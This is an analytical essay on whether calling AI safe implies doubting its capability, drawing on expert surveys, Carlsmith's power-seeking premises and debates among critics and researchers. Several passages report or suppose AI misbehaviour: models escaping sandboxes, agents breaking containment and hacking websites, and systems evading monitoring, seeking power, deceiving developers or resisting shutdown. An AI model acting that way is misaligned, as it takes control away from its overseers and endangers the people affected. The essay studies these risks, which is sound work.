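# Does calling AI safe imply thinking it weak? Capability and harmlessness as a dilemma

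## The argument and its terms

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) safety largely concern two questions: how capable AI systems will become and how much harm they will do. Some people think the answer to the first settles the second. In their view, nobody can consistently expect AI to become very powerful and stay harmless, so anyone who calls AI safe must doubt, perhaps without admitting it, that it will become very powerful. The usual reply, called decoupling, is that developers can make a system more capable without a matching increase in the harm it does.

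Jason Crawford, who writes essays on technological progress, argues that the more good a person expects from AI in fields such as science, engineering and education, the more damage that person should think AI will be able to do with the same intelligence. He compares AI to powerful energy sources, which made people more productive but also made industrial accidents more dangerous and weapons more destructive. He is criticising the habit of letting good feelings about a technology influence every belief about it.

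Crawford claims only that AI will be *able* to do damage. This is a claim about capability, meaning what a system can do when somebody directs it at a task, whether or not it ever does. He leaves open its propensity, meaning how often a system does a harmful thing it can do when it has the occasion. In the same essay he argues against worrying too much about AI systems that seek power, because he thinks the argument about them is still only a thought experiment. So Crawford expects a great deal of AI and grants that it could do great damage, but he rejects one of the main reasons for alarm. Either he is inconsistent or the argument needs more than he has put into it.

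### Premises and two conclusions

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will become very capable, able to match or beat the best people in science, engineering and most other skilled work.
2. The abilities that let a system do great good in those fields would also let it do great harm.
3. A system that is able to do great harm will sooner or later do it, on its own account or at somebody's bidding.
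4. So very capable AI will be dangerous (from 2 and 3).
5. Anyone who thinks clearly about AI accepts 2 and 3.
6. So anyone who thinks clearly and still calls AI harmless must doubt 1.

Crawford supplies only the second premise. Step 4 is a conclusion about the world, and step 6 is a conclusion about people. Together they form the dilemma that one must either doubt AI's capability or accept that it is dangerous.

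Either conclusion could be true while the other is false. Someone who rejects premise 3 may be badly wrong, and AI may turn out to be a disaster, but that person has not contradicted themselves and need not think AI weak. It could also turn out that everyone who now calls AI safe happens to doubt its capability, but AI goes on to be both powerful and harmless. Asking people what they believe therefore bears on step 6, and testing AI systems bears on step 4.

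*The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a strong form of step 4. The institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anybody develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Because the forecast covers only this decade, it is compatible with the view that the same capability, reached later and after more work, might not lead to catastrophe.

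The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to step 6 in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical academic colleagues would have agreed that people should panic if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or if AI solved one of the Clay Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. (An agent plans and takes actions towards a goal, rather than only answering questions.) He thinks those things have now happened, and he has lost patience with people who respond by naming some new feat that would worry them. His account supports step 6 less than it first seems to. The old calm rested openly on AI's weakness, but if that had been its only basis, it should have ended once AI could do these things. People who are still calm must have some other reason, or no reason they have examined,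 and neither is the same as thinking AI weak. Aaronson is also describing a type of person he has met, and he doesn't say how many there are.

### Why "capable and harmless" is no contradiction

Harmless, here, means causing no damage of the kind under discussion. The kind has to be named each time, because a system can pose no threat of extinction and still help swindlers empty bank accounts. With that fixed, there are four possible positions:

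- **Capable and harmful.** This is MIRI's forecast.
- **Weak and harmless.** Aaronson's colleagues held something like this twenty years ago, at least about an AI takeover.
- **Weak and harmful.** The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes, denies that there is any risk of superintelligence coming, and sees the danger in the "technofascists" who control the software.
- **Capable and harmless.** This is the position that the dilemma rules out.

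Prescod-Weinstein's position shows that doubting AI's capability is not enough to conclude that it is safe. A mediocre mass surveillance system can do a lot of damage if the wrong people control it.

As for the last position, two claims contradict each other only if no possible situation makes both true, and here such a situation is easy to describe. A locksmith might be able to open every front door on a street but burgle none of the houses. Similarly, a future AI system might be able to design a new pathogen but never try to, and refuse everyone who asks it to. This description is coherent even if nobody knows how to build such a system. The orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, also allows for it. Premises 1 and 2 therefore don't entail step 4 on their own. The argument depends on premise 3, which links being able to do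 harm with doing it.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a recent argument from capability to danger in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, and the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took this as a warning. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is short of weapons grade, though the process line might be able to enrich it further.

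The analogy works well for showing how one capability leads to another. Whether the methods carry over from proofs to AI research is an empirical question that one theorem cannot settle. Even if they do, premise 3 still needs evidence about the further steps from capability to harm. Enriched uranium kills people only if someone builds a weapon from it and uses it, and governments work hard to prevent that.

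### Three factors

It helps to take one named harm and ask what has to happen for it to come about. Let the harm be a cyberattack, by an AI system or with its help, that cuts off a whole country's electricity for a month at some point in the next ten years. Then:

P(harm) = P(the system could cause it) × P(it tries, or somebody directs it to, given that it could) × P(nothing stops it, given both)

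This is the ordinary multiplication rule for probabilities, and it is exact for an attack, since an attack needs all three. Harms that can also happen by accident need a further term. Crawford gives the example of bridges, some of which collapse even though they have no will of their own and nobody designs them to collapse.

The second factor covers both misalignment, where the system tries to cause harm on its own because it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and misuse, where a person directs it to. Agents make misalignment more pressing, because a system that only answers questions needs someone else to carry out the attack. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm without removing the model's capability, such as trained refusals, filters and limits on access. They mostly affect the third factor, though limiting access also reduces the number of people who could direct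 the system at a power grid.

Now some invented numbers, which are nobody's forecast. Say there is a 2% chance that the system could cause the blackout, a 30% chance that it tries or somebody directs it to, and a 50% chance that nothing stops it:

0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003

That is 3 in 1,000. If better models raise the first factor to 0.9 and the other two stay the same, the risk becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, or more than one in eight. For the risk to stay at 0.003, the product of the second and third factors has to fall 45-fold, from 0.15 to about 0.0033. If developers and defenders split that reduction evenly, each factor would have to fall to less than a sixth of its old value.

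In the first version, nearly all the safety comes from the 0.02. A case for safety that rests on the system being unable to cause the harm is an inability argument. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 ties a possible loss of control to systems that can evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, and judges that current systems lack these abilities at the level required. Such an argument holds only while the system remains unable to cause the harm. By July 2026, Mowshowitz was writing in *AI #178* about OpenAI models that had repeatedly broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. These escapes are far from a loss of control of the world, but they show the first factor rising.

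The first factor also has a limit, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If it starts at 0.02, it can grow at most 50-fold. Once a system can certainly cause a given harm, more capability changes the risk of that harm only through the other two factors.

Capability does change the other factors, so the arithmetic above, which held them fixed, is only a first approximation. The second factor may rise because misalignment gets worse, and Mowshowitz expects that it "by default will only get worse". The factor may also rise with no change in propensity, because people give a more useful system more to do. If the propensity were one in a million per occasion, an invented figure, the chance of at least one attempt over a million independent occasions would be about 63%. But a system that understands its instructions better may misread them less often, which would lower the second factor.

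The third factor is just as unsettled. A stronger system may evade a monitor that would have caught a weaker one, but defenders with the same system can use it to find and repair weak points in the grid first. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer may vary by harm.

The word "decoupling" is also ambiguous. If the first factor rises 45-fold and the risk only doubles, a defender of decoupling can claim success because harm has not risen in proportion to capability, but the risk is still twice what it was. For "capable and harmless" to hold, the later factors must fall at least as fast as the first one rises, and the risk must have been negligible to begin with.

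### Safe by default, or safe if certain work is done

People who call AI safe can mean two things. They may mean that it is safe by default, so the harm stays small if developers carry on as they are. Or they may mean that the harm stays small if people do certain work first, whether that is technical research, regulation or an international agreement. Someone can make the second claim and still expect a disaster. In the invented figures used earlier, the risk is 0.003 if the work gets done and 0.135 if it doesn't. If there is a 60% chance that it gets done, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.003 + 0.4 × 0.135, or about 0.056, and almost all of that comes from the case in which the work never happens.

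Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a conditional claim on 22 November 2026. He wrote on X that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, "is arriving". He clearly does not think AI is weak. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported that Wang called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" next to the Riemann Hypothesis. In extracts published in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thinks AI will probably become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, and he attributes the remaining gaps to know-how, plumbing and experimentation. He also accepts Crawford's link. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him on the same models "massively accelerating biological research, weapons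 research, economic research, and more".

Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better versions of themselves, or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans. Yet he strongly believes that a future in which all humans have more agency is possible. TheWrap quotes him as saying this would likely require the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'". So he sees AI as dangerous on the default path, and as avoiding that danger only if people change course. He is a counterexample to step 6 only if "calls AI safe" includes people who think AI could be made safe.

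Wang says little in the post about what the different actions would be, and The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he does not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the default path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the essay but found "no hint of what alternative he has in mind". Fithian's own alternative is to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China. In a follow-up post the next day, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, Wang insisted that "this path is not inevitable". He cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

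A lab that holds back self-improvement limits the first factor, capability, at least for a while. Wang's posts allow for two kinds of good future. One depends on nobody building the system that is 1,000 times smarter, so its safety rests partly on limited capability, as the dilemma's defenders would predict. The other depends on alignment research that makes such a system safe to run, which would be a real case of decoupling safety from limited capability.

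Plan A, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his forecasting team at the AI Futures Project, is far more explicit about its conditions. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a world on course for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, which would either end the world or leave it under a permanent techno-oligarchy. The United States then makes only good choices, most importantly a joint regulatory regime with China, and the scenario follows the results year by year to 2040. The essay calls the scenario a wish list, not a prediction. The forecasters can thus believe that AI will be very capable and that people could still reach a good outcome, while thinking it quite likely that people will fail to reach it.

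## What people who expect no catastrophe say about capability

If calling AI safe requires doubting its capability, then people who think a catastrophe very unlikely should also think very capable AI unlikely. Several researchers have put both questions, or something close to them, to the same people. Catastrophe here means existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a loss about as large and as permanent. Calling that unlikely is a much narrower claim than calling AI harmless.

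### Tools and agents in a survey of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, which is close to premise 1 of the dilemma.

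The answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who think future AIs will be tools without goals also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters are correlations between answers, and Field does not report how many people belong to each.

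The three core beliefs of the tool view do not include a belief that AI will be weak. People who hold the tool view also tend to want AGI sooner. On the statement about turning AIs off, people who want AGI soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 for people who never want it built. People are unlikely to want AGI soon if they expect it to be weak. But Field asked when people *want* AGI, and he reports nothing about when they expect it.

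Two other statements are more directly about capability. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and Field reports that this belief correlates highly with the others, as we would expect if the dilemma holds. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers were more confident in those methods than academics (a mean of 3.57 against 2.40) and much less inclined to call the risks overstated (1.57 against 3.27). These results give some support to the idea that people who are less worried about AI also tend to doubt its capability.

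The support is weak, though. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a date with a judgement about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in thirty years could agree or disagree. Industry respondents also don't fit the pattern. They were slightly less inclined than academics to dismiss AGI as too far away (2.93 against 3.18), but more inclined to call the risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27). Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the reported means suggest that only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry answered. Every mean Field gives for the first group is a multiple of 1/7, and every mean for the second is a multiple of 1/14.

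Field's headline figure is that 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the body of the paper), while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). Someone can consistently think that people exaggerate a risk and still want researchers to be concerned about it. Many who call the risks overstated are therefore not calling AI safe.

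Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and people who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. If he is right, some people are calm because they haven't met the argument, and we can't infer from their calm how capable they expect AI to be. But the correlation is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short articles to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology. Their views shifted only slightly, and he could not show that the articles had a significant effect.

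The written comments include reasons that the averages don't show. One respondent objected that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", which is plain doubt about capability. Another wrote that intelligence and autonomy are orthogonal and that language models have no intrinsic motivations, which is a claim about propensity. The same respondent added that these models lack the reasoning abilities to produce new knowledge. A person can hold both reasons at once, and a survey that measures only agreement can't show which one explains their answer.

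### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate numerical forecasts of AI capability and catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

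The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and in moderated video calls, and had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe was strict. It required extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

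The two groups hardly differed on capability. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that somebody would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The organisers had picked the sceptics for their low estimates of risk, so the 0.12% is unsurprising, but they had not picked them for their views on capability.

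If we assume that all the risk comes from worlds with powerful AI, and treat each group's medians as one person's answers, the sceptics' chance of catastrophe *given* powerful AI is 0.12% ÷ 0.90, or about 0.13%, and the concerned group's is 20% ÷ 0.88, or about 23%. Making powerful AI certain would barely raise either group's overall estimate of catastrophe. The sceptics are therefore a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that people who expect no catastrophe must doubt AI's capability. They also seem to have understood the concerned group's argument, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's case well.

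The sceptics are more doubtful about higher levels of capability. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One of the main disagreements was about how long AI would take to get *far* beyond humans in all relevant domains. Many sceptics expected it to become very powerful eventually, but after 2100. Some also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics therefore expect AI to be very capable in the sense of outperforming people at almost all paid cognitive work, and still see little risk. But many of them doubt that it will become overwhelmingly superior this century, and in that sense the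 dilemma describes them fairly well.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived.

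The conditional forecasts better show what each side's confidence rests on. Participants considered events that might happen by 2030 and said how each would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution to it, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. This may partly reflect distrust of the judges, since the concerned team would choose the experts who decided whether the problem was solved. Still, it suggests that the sceptics weren't counting on a solution to alignment. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median sceptic would halve the estimate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, so slow progress in capability does account for some of the sceptics' confidence.

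Learning about ordinary advances in AI would do little to bring the groups together. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, finding out whether AI had solved novel mathematical problems would widen the disagreement by about 1.6% on average. The most useful question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would close about 5% of the gap on average.

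The sceptics still saw a risk of serious harm from AI. Their median estimate was 0.12% for existential catastrophe, but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put 30% and the concerned group 40% on at least one of a set of very bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

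### Carlsmith's six premises

Medians for a whole group can't say which step of the argument a particular person rejects. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into steps and put a number on each. Joseph Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also paid for the adversarial collaboration. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

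1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. The doubt is mainly that collections of specialised systems might do the same work.
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
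5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the separate premises. He calls the figures unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

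Someone who was certain of the first premise, about capability, and agreed with Carlsmith on everything else would put the chance of this kind of catastrophe before 2070 at 0.051 ÷ 0.65, or about 8%. That leaves about a 92% chance of avoiding it. The estimate excludes misuse, and misalignment in which the AI doesn't seek power. Most of the reassurance in his estimate comes from the later premises, though an 8% chance of permanent disempowerment is far from safe.

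Twelve reviewers published their own estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their final medians from May 2023. The table below shows those medians beside Carlsmith's own numbers and those from six of the reviews, all in per cent. The last column divides each overall estimate by the probability given to premise 1, to show what the estimate would be if capability were certain.

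| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1tn damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall | If 1 is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | 84 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 8 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 | 20 |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2.2 |
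| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |

Wallace comes closest to the person the dilemma describes. He gives only a 10% chance that such systems become feasible by 2070, but he thinks they would very probably do great damage if they did and the other conditions held. If premise 1 were certain, his overall estimate would rise from 2% to 20%, well above Carlsmith's 8%.

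Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave low estimates partly because they expected slow progress. That expectation is the biggest reason Aschenbrenner's estimate is lower than Carlsmith's. But even if capability were certain, Aschenbrenner's estimate would be only 2% and Garfinkel's 1.3%. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless progress was explosive or the systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Garfinkel suspected that developers might easily select for AI that doesn't seek power.

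Thorstad gives the lowest estimate of overall risk, yet he puts 75% on the capability premise (premise 1), which is higher than Carlsmith's own figure. His estimate is low almost entirely because he gives 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. One anonymous reviewer puts 90% on capability and thinks alignment will probably be hard, but gives only a 10% chance that deployed systems go on to do a trillion dollars of damage, because early failures would prompt people to fix the problem. A second anonymous reviewer puts the overall risk below 0.001%, but may have misread the later premises.

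Doubting capability is enough to make someone expect no catastrophe, but many people who don't doubt it expect none either. Of the twelve reviewers, the three who gave premise 1 a probability of 30% or less all put the risk of catastrophe at 2% or below. The final estimate is the product of the probabilities of all the premises, so it can't exceed the probability of premise 1. The reviewers who gave premise 1 at least 75% put the risk anywhere from 0.00002% to over 77%.

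The superforecasters make the same point as a group. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises and lower ones to each of the last three. Multiplying their first three probabilities by his last three gives about 10%, while multiplying his first three by their last three gives about 0.1%. So the difference between their overall estimates comes from what they expect to happen after somebody deploys the systems.

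The superforecasters' 1% partly reflects their view of what counts as an existential catastrophe, as well as how they expect AI to behave. They gave only a 40% chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would count as one, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. Their medians also imply roughly a 10% chance that misaligned AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, so by that measure they expect far more harm than the 1% suggests.

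Premise 1 requires only systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks. Whether such systems could take power from everybody else depends partly on how much better they are, so a low number on premise 5 may include doubts about capability that don't affect premise 1. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly gave a high probability to human-level AI but a very late date for AI that runs the world. We can't tell from the published medians how much of the scepticism is doubt about the system's strength and how much is confidence in the people trying to stop it.

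Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises may also push estimates down. When people judge a later premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones are true, and they may hesitate to give any single premise a probability near 100%. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate is 1%. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%.

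### Who answered, and when

None of these samples represents AI researchers in general. Field's respondents chose to reply, perhaps because the subject already interested them, and only 87 of the 111 reached the last third of his survey. The institute recruited its 22 participants because they disagreed. Carlsmith says the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for being worried. His employer, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' review of his report. That doesn't necessarily mean they were biased, and they did disagree with him.

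It is also unclear how much to trust superforecasters on questions that resolve decades from now. Carlsmith did not move far towards their view, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him and partly because their record is less proven over such long periods. A commenter on his post who had taken part in the institute's earlier 2022 tournament objected that most superforecasters there had not engaged deeply with the arguments, and that "barely any arguing happened" in the commenter's own subgroup. The adversarial collaboration was partly an attempt to fix that, but its participants still converged very little.

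All the answers are old by the standards of this field and predate the sandbox escapes of 2026. Carlsmith's numbers date from 2021, the forecasters' from 2023, and Field published in February 2025. Aschenbrenner wrote his review before *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay about a dramatic near future with AI, and it is hard to believe he would still give premise 1 only 25%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, so the less worried group also expected slower progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

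Faster progress can't add much to the probability of the first premise for people who already put it at 80% or 90%. The superforecasters' 1% would rise only to 1.3%. But faster progress could make the later premises more probable, because rapid advances leave the world less time to learn from early failures and correct them, as Carlsmith points out. The same system may therefore be more dangerous if it arrives in 2030 than in 2065.

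The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said in advance how much one such surprise would change their forecasts. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise tenfold, to 1%.

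## Researchers who doubt that AI will get that far

In 2016 a panel of seventeen researchers wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel worked for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University. In AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)*, the panel also called the frightening AI of films and novels fictional and wrote that real AI was changing daily life almost entirely for the better. The dilemma describes the panel well, since it dismissed the worst fear about AI because it thought AI would probably never get that far.

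They still thought AI could do harm. They wanted people to address its potential for abuse, and they warned that predictive policing might lead to unjustified monitoring of innocent people. Their doubts about AI's capability were only an argument against the fear of superhuman machines.

Their reason for doubt was that AI systems in 2016 each did one kind of task, and every new application took years of focused research. That was a sensible reason to think superhuman machines were not close, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. It is also much weaker now, since a single language model can write software, summarise contracts and work on open problems in mathematics.

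The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), likened the panel to leading cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there will never be a cure. He found it odd to defend AI by saying that it will never succeed. He suspected tribalism, with researchers uniting to defend AI because they felt attacked. If he is right, the panel's doubt came from a wish to defend the field and is weak evidence about what AI can do.

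Russell also asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible, but it doesn't address when such AI might arrive. He was a little unfair to write that the panel had provided no arguments or evidence whatever, because its remarks on specialised systems are at least an argument about the near future.

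Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, dismissed the worry by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because we let them. A machine therefore wouldn't need to beat people at everything to be dangerous to them.

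Russell quotes a more modest claim by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". On this view, the problem may be real one day but is too far off to matter now.

Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. For illustration, suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2060 and making it safe takes thirty years. The work would then have to start by 2030, and starting earlier would be prudent because nobody knows either number.

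Ng could answer that astronomers know what an asteroid is and how it moves, whereas early safety researchers had to guess at the design of a machine nobody could build, so much of their work might turn out to be useless. That is a fair objection to some early research, but it gives no reason to think the machine will be safe once somebody builds it. Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because companies were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He said their effort was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

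### Newport and Marcus on extinction

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low, and that his worry was a superintelligence created by AI systems improving themselves.

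Two well-known critics of the AI industry published replies on 10 September. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), denied that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. He wrote that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, we are many key technical innovations away. Both companies build large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Newport thinks that scaling them (making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power) won't be nearly enough.

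Newport and Hubinger therefore disagree mainly about whether today's models can produce much more capable successors, since they largely agree about the danger of extinction from today's models themselves. Newport calls recursive self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with technical details.

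He may be right about some of those discussions, but an idea isn't wrong just because it is sixty years old. His essay also gives no technical reason why AI systems could not produce the missing innovations themselves. His argument needs one, because if AI can do the research, it matters much less that people don't yet know how to build a superintelligence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), told readers they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He had been saying similar things for years. In The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (June 2023), he thought existential threats might be overblown for the time being, but urged caution about how fast companies were developing AI.

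Marcus makes two main technical arguments. The first is that LLMs have reached a "point of diminishing returns" from scaling, as he told Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. The second is that LLMs lack world models, which are internal representations of what the world is like and how things in it behave. A system without one can write a fluent description of an event that could not happen. In 2026 he was still calling for world models and for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

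Marcus gives LLMs' lack of world models as a reason to doubt that they will become generally intelligent and also as a reason not to trust them. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he complained that nobody can really align LLMs. They make things up even when told not to, and he thinks an instruction not to harm people is no more reliable.

Some arguments against extinction don't depend on AI being weak. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (2026), Josh Marshall reports Marcus's complaint that most of the AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls such predictions prophecies that depend on untestable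 assumptions. He and his colleagues had studied whether nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate could cause extinction. They would not rule it out, but they found that each route required human action and that anyone who tried would face significant constraints. These arguments could hold even if AI became very capable, though a much more intelligent attacker might overcome constraints that would stop a human one.

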